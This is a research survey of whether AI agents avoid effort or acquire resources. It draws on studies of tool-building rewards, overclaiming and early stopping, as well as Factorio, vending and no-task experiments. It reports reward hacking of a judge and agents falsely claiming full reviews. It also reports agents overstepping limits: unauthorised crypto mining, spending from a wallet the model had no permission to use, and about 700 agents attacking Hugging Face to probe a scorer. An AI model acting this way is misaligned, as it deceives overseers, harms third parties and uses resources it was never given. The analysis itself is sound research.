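In a using task, the model has up to five turns to answer a question with an existing tool. A correct answer earns two points times a multiplier that falls as the model takes more turns, and a wrong answer earns nothing. By the published formula, a correct answer earns 1.76 points in one turn, 1.52 in two, and 0.6 in five.

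SMITH therefore rewards the model for succeeding, writing tools and finishing quickly. But the penalty for turns applies only to using a tool, so the model isn't penalized for spending thousands of tokens writing one. The harness also determines which tasks are for building tools. The model never has to compare the effort of making a tool with the effort it would save, so the reward gives it no practice in applying the break-even rule.

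On ten categories left out of training, the model answered 79.9% of questions correctly. It scored 55.7% when it reasoned in words before training, and 58.3% when it made tools by the method of Cai and colleagues. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.1% with that method. This larger model did better with SMITH's tools than with its own, scoring 76.6% rather than 70.2% across 25 tasks. More than half of that gain came from the 13 categories used in SMITH's training, but the larger model also gained 2.6 points on the ten left out.

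SMITH wrote only 100 tokens per question, compared with 3,206 for reasoning in words. A model doesn't have much left to write once a function does the calculation. The penalty for turns can explain little of the difference, because the untrained model wrote only 174 tokens with Cai and colleagues' method.

When Tam and colleagues tested each tool on one question instead of 16, accuracy on the new categories fell from 78.3% to 73.9%. Without the judge, it fell to 67.8%. In an earlier version, though, the judge gave higher marks to code divided into many helper functions and took off only half the marks if the description named a function that didn't exist. The model learned to write tools that scored well with the judge but couldn't run, and the share of tools whose description and code didn't match jumped from 2.6% to 23.9% in one training step.

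### Doing less than the user asked

A reward can also favour work that only looks finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review for tasks such as auditing security or checking mathematical proofs. Each set fitted in the model's context. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

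In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The final report then usually hid the gap:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap | Incomplete runs that admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
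| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents that skipped files but claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that touched every file missed 32%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers made the reviews demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

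Models differ greatly in how often they stop early. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole software projects and counted a run as stopping early if the agent declared it finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did so on 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 on 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra claimed success in three of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 38. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases for patients, 32% of the reports that clearly claimed completion came from unfinished runs.

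Agents also do work that turns out to be unnecessary. *Termination Lag* (2026) saved the code after each step of a bug fix and later tested every version. In successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the agent had fixed the bug. Agents spent about half or more of those steps checking their work. Checking was sensible because they couldn't see the official tests, but a model with a strong dislike of effort would probably have stopped sooner.

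### A dislike of effort or a flaw in the reward

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training might produce false claims. If graders see only the final report, a confident claim of a full review can score higher than an honest admission that the review was incomplete. Alternatively, the training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report, so they never learn from the reward that finishing a job differs from claiming to have finished it.

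Some direct evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

The mistakes also tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. All nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, while none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure proved wrong. If the mistakes were random, some reports would probably have understated the work, although an admission of failure is harder to disprove.

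A flawed grader better explains why the model falsely claimed to have read every file than why it left some unread. If reading had no downside for the model, it could read them all and make the same claim truthfully. Something else has to make it stop, such as a penalty for length or a habit learned from short training tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short interactions led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue. Such a habit would save effort on the current job, but it would give a model no reason to do extra work on a tool for later use.

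Agents sometimes leave work unfinished simply because they can't find the right steps, which was the main problem in BABA-Bench. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of full success rose from 29.8% to 91.5% when the researchers gave it a working route. Following a known route also takes less work, so this result doesn't completely rule out effort-saving as a cause, but most of the failures seem to come from not knowing what to do next.

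*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its code to the wrong branch of a project and reported that it was done. Using the right branch would have taken about as much work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max was supposed to carry out a research project but stopped after four turns with only a hypothesis, saying it was ready for the next instruction. That looks more like a chatbot waiting for its user than a model trying to avoid work.

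### Choosing shorter versions of tedious tasks

Letting models choose how much work to do is a fairer test of whether they dislike effort. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and had them complete the one they chose. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors.

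For answers of the same length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (correlation 0.83). Among nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues conclude that models are averse to tedium, and that saving tokens can't explain this aversion because the models didn't avoid long creative tasks in the same way. More capable models also did more when the researchers gave them free time and tools. This counts against a general dislike of effort, at least if tokens are a fair measure of effort.

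The tedious tasks were also easier to get wrong, however. Sorting 160 words has one right answer, and a longer list offers more chances for error, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same sense. A tendency to avoid mistakes could therefore lead to the same choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also had no versions of the models from before their later training, so they couldn't tell whether the preference came from imitating people who find such work boring.

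An aversion to tedium could still lead an agent to write tools. It might write a script for the fifty spreadsheets because adding up columns is repetitive, even if the script saved few tokens. Such an agent would have no reason to write more scripts when tokens became more expensive. The experiment could test this by also letting the model write a script to do the longer version. Adding creative tasks with checkable answers would help show whether the models were avoiding tedium or mistakes.

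## How far present agents go towards acquiring resources

An agent that writes a script to avoid the work of adding up columns might, for the same reason, rent a faster machine or pass the columns to a second agent on a computer it has no permission to use. This progression has five steps: writing a script, storing it, setting up automation that runs without the agent, spending an allotted budget on more capacity, and gaining resources beyond the allotment. Experiments with skill libraries cover only the first two. Evidence on the other three comes from a game about factories, simulated shops, agents given no task, and a few incidents in which agents used resources their developers hadn't given them.

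### Why skill-library experiments stop at storing tools

Agents in these experiments have a fixed allowance and work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. SkillCraft, for example, set a token limit for each task. Skills helped agents stay under the limit, but unused tokens didn't carry over to the next task.

A stored function brings the agent no new money, computing power or access, because it only combines calls that the agent could already make. The tasks don't offer these things either. Looking up dog breeds, for example, gives an agent no passwords or computing power. Voyager collects iron and diamonds in Minecraft, but it is prompted to discover as many things as it can, and the diamonds are worth nothing outside the game.

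The results therefore can't show that agents would hold back from acquiring resources. An agent that would take over another department's computers if it had the chance could write the same functions for looking up dog breeds as an agent that never would.

Automation is missing for a simpler reason. The work ends with the task, so a scheduled job would have nothing left to do.

### Factories that run by themselves

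Factorio is a game about automation in which players mine ore, turn it into parts and gradually replace their own labour with machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) lets language models play it by writing short Python programs that inspect the world, craft items and place machines. An agent can also define functions and call them for the rest of the game.

A function and a machine save different kinds of work. A function for placing a drill beside a chest saves the agent from rewriting the same code, but the agent still has to call it each time. Once the drill has power, it fills the chest with ore without further code.

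Research in the game is also a clear case of investment. To research a technology, the agent has to build a laboratory, power it and supply it with manufactured science packs. This uses up materials that could have gone into more production, and brings nothing back until the research unlocks a better machine.

Hopkins and colleagues tested six models, all released before March 2025, in two settings. In lab play, agents had 24 tasks, such as building a production line for plastic bars, with the materials supplied and all research already unlocked. In open play, they started in a new world with the instruction to "build the largest factory possible". Each model had eight runs of 5,000 steps, with one program per step. The score was the value of everything the agent had produced.

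Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest median score in open play, 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was also the only model that consistently spent resources on research, although Hopkins and colleagues say in their introduction that GPT-4o invested heavily too. After Claude unlocked electric mining drills around step 3,000, its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000, which the researchers attribute to its investment in research.

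That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If the score is a running total, as its definition suggests, Claude gained about 67 points per step over the first 3,000 steps but only about 47 per step over the last 2,000. Its output of iron plates rose after it placed the new drills, and the score might have grown even more slowly without them. Testing this would have required runs in which Claude did no research.

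Two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, built simple automated lines in lab play but rarely tried to in open play. Gemini once crafted more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps, so it probably had no strong dislike of repetitive work. Current models may not share the other problems, such as failing to coordinate more than about six machines.

### Why the Factorio agents reinvested

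The simplest explanation for Claude's research is that it was following instructions. Hopkins and colleagues asked agents to build the largest possible factory and scored them on output, so reinvesting resources in production was the task. The prompt also included a guide with code for common patterns.

The agents couldn't have saved themselves any work in open play, because every run lasted 5,000 steps. A better factory raised an agent's score but didn't reduce the number of programs it had to submit. Lab play did set a target, but it was a rate of output that the machines had to reach by themselves, so agents couldn't meet it by crafting items by hand.

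The game could test whether an agent saves effort if the experimenter ordered a fixed number of gears and let the agent stop once it had them. Suppose the agent can craft ten gears by hand in one step, or spend 40 steps building a production line and one more waiting for it to fill the order. An order for 100 gears takes 10 steps by hand, and an order for 2,000 takes 200. As with the doors in the vault game, an agent that wanted to save steps would build the line only for the large order. If it kept adding machines after filling the order, it would seem to value growth for its own sake.

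Hopkins and colleagues suggest using Factorio to study instrumental convergence, by measuring how agents balance gathering resources, expanding their territory and defending it. The fixed order would help there too, because any agent that obeys an instruction to build the largest factory will expand, whatever else it values.

The agents could in principle have gained resources illegitimately by exploiting a flaw in the game or in the software connecting them to it. Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct examples of this, though an agent occasionally caused the game to reset. They had not trained the agents on the game, and they warn that doing so might bring out such behaviour.

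### Managing money in simulated shops

Business simulations give an agent a budget to spend. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent runs a vending machine. It can search for products, send emails, and check its stock and its balance. The harness supplies a second agent, which stands in for a worker who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward, and the main agent can also choose to wait until the next day.

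The agent has to buy stock to make money. None of the tools that Backlund and Petersson describe lets it buy computing power or pay for more copies of itself, and its helper is free. Its profits therefore don't make its own work any easier, as spending on capacity would in the spreadsheet example.

*AutoVend* (October 2026) extends the problem to a network of machines that share a warehouse. Stock in the warehouse earns nothing until it reaches a machine, and each restocking trip costs money. The five agents tested could spend a budget, but four of them did worse than a much simpler program that followed fixed rules for managing inventory.

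Deciding how often to make a paid trip is similar to applying the break-even rule. If a trip costs $20, an agent that brings four weeks of stock at once saves $60 over one that goes every week, but it ties up more money and risks bringing drinks that nobody wants. An agent might make fewer trips to increase profit or to reduce its work, and its accounts would look the same either way.

A benchmark could separate the profit motive from a dislike of effort by offering the agent a service that restocks the machines automatically, for slightly more than the agent would pay to arrange the trips itself. An agent interested only in profit would refuse, unless managing the trips led it to make costly mistakes. An agent that disliked effort might accept the lower profit. Neither benchmark includes such an offer, so reinvestment in these shops shows only that agents pursue the goal they have, with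 varying skill.

### What agents do without a task

If agents gathered resources when no task called for them, following instructions couldn't explain it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models with a prompt saying they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the harness restarted it with that note and its full history. Its only tools were a memory store and a way to message the person running the experiment.

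The runs fell into three groups. In seven, including every run with GPT-5 and o3, the agent took up projects. In four, it experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, it reflected philosophically on its own nature. One GPT-5 agent built a system for managing its own knowledge, which resembles a skill library, though the agent had no assigned work to use it on. An o3 agent designed an algorithm and wrote a Python simulation that it could not run.

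No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. Szeider's averages for each model add up to 79 messages over the 18 runs, and an agent could have used any of them to request more memory, internet access or a way to run its code.

This is weak evidence against a general drive to acquire resources. The agents could gain resources only by asking, since the harness prevented any action outside the memory store and the messages. Even if all 18 runs were independent, finding no cases would still allow a true rate as high as about 15%, and three runs of one model with the same prompt aren't very independent. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which may have steered it towards thinking rather than gathering resources. The models date from 2025, and Szeider suspects that the patterns reflect their training data.

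Later experiments give agents more freedom. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the agent chose its own task, though a user could still send prompts and feedback. With this freedom, it read its own source code, kept working notes outside the model and pursued projects over several steps. Keeping notes is similar to storing a tool, and it doesn't take resources from anyone else.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes agents with no fixed objective that interact with the outside world, and studies whether they persist, adapt and form relationships. It also cites a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami based on Sugarscape, a model in which simulated creatures gather sugar to stay alive. In that simulation, language-model agents sometimes put survival ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors when resources were scarce.

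That is a clear case, at least inside a simulation, of agents seeking resources that their task didn't require. But survival in the simulation depends on resources, so the agents were responding to scarcity, and attacking a competitor isn't an obvious way to avoid work. An experiment on effort could guarantee survival and let the agents use sugar to skip some of the assigned work. If they still gathered more sugar when the work was heavier, they would be acquiring it to save effort.

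### What agents can acquire when told to

Szeider's agents had few means of acquiring anything, so the experiment couldn't show what they were able to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured agents' ability separately in 2025. It gave them some of the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself and survive without human help, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files, and keeping the copy running.

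The best agents managed many of these parts. They could rent machines from cloud computing companies, for instance, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of copying themselves but were improving quickly. Current models can probably do more.

If an agent rents a machine because a tester told it to, we learn that it can do so, but not whether it would rent one on its own initiative to get through fifty spreadsheets. The best available evidence on that question comes from agents that took resources nobody had told them to take.

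### Mining cryptocurrency during training

While a team backed by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training a model called ROME, Alibaba's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, and some of that traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. They then matched the alert times to episodes in which the agent was running code, and found in the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

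The agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks, whereas gathering resources was the assigned task in the Factorio and vending-machine cases.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the incident with warnings about instrumental convergence. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training agents to use tools. But the mining would be instrumental in the usual sense only if the money were a means to some further goal, and the team's account doesn't mention any plan to spend it.

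The mining is even harder to explain as an attempt to save effort, because it added steps to the agent's work and took processors away from training without making any task easier. Intruders often mine cryptocurrency on computers they have broken into, so the agent may have copied a pattern from text about such attacks. That is a guess, and the team's description of the logs doesn't show why the agent did it.

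### Paying a fee from someone else's wallet

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that testing the app meant paying fees on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network whose tokens have little real-world value. After trying and failing to get free tokens, the model paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use.

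Schenck (2026), in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*, writes that the model looked for an account with enough funds to complete the task. Its reasoning briefly touched on whether this was ethical, then concluded that such funds were "effectively abandoned". The model's behaviour fits the definition of resource acquisition, though the amount was trivial.

The model could have told the user that it had no tokens. It could also have falsely claimed that the test had worked, much as many of the agents that Smyth and colleagues studied made false claims about files they hadn't read. Either would have taken less work than finding and using the wallet. If the model kept trying to finish the task and didn't consider asking for help, the wallet may have been the quickest way left. Even then, the model would have taken the tokens because it needed them to finish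 the task, and saving effort would explain only why it used the wallet to get them.

### Looking for clues to a score

In the largest incident, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

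The agents also built shared tools, set up automatic monitors, handed work to one another, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. Nobody had told them to do this, so their tool-building was less scripted than any in the skill-library experiments.

Some of the coordination did save work. The agent that gave out many of the assignments complained of "too many duplicate efforts". But the project as a whole took a great deal of work, with more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task so that others could learn from the result. An agent that wanted to minimise its own effort would have had no reason to volunteer for these. The agents saved work in order to get a better score, much as Omohundro's chess robot would want both more computing power and a more efficient search.

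Other incidents don't involve acquisition in any useful sense. OpenAI describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which a faulty setting gave its models internet access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A model that goes after the real domain because of that coincidence isn't trying to gain anything.

### Whether any agent took resources to save effort

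None of these cases shows an agent acquiring resources to avoid work. That would require the agent to pass over a permitted way of finishing the job because it was more work. ROME's mining didn't help to finish any job. The model with the trading app had already tried the permitted way of getting tokens. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible to complete honestly.

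The spreadsheet agent that finds a password can do all fifty files by hand or with a script, and using the other department's computer would only make the job quicker. Thorstad's point about robbing a bank applies most directly to this kind of choice. The incidents provide little evidence about it, because in none of them did the agent have an honest method that would have worked but taken longer than the dishonest one.

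Such cases could exist without anyone having reported them. Mining sets off a firewall and an attack on another company leads to an investigation, but an agent that borrows a colleague's faster server for ten minutes might leave only a line in a log. Even serious incidents can surface late. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two of its newly disclosed incidents as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.
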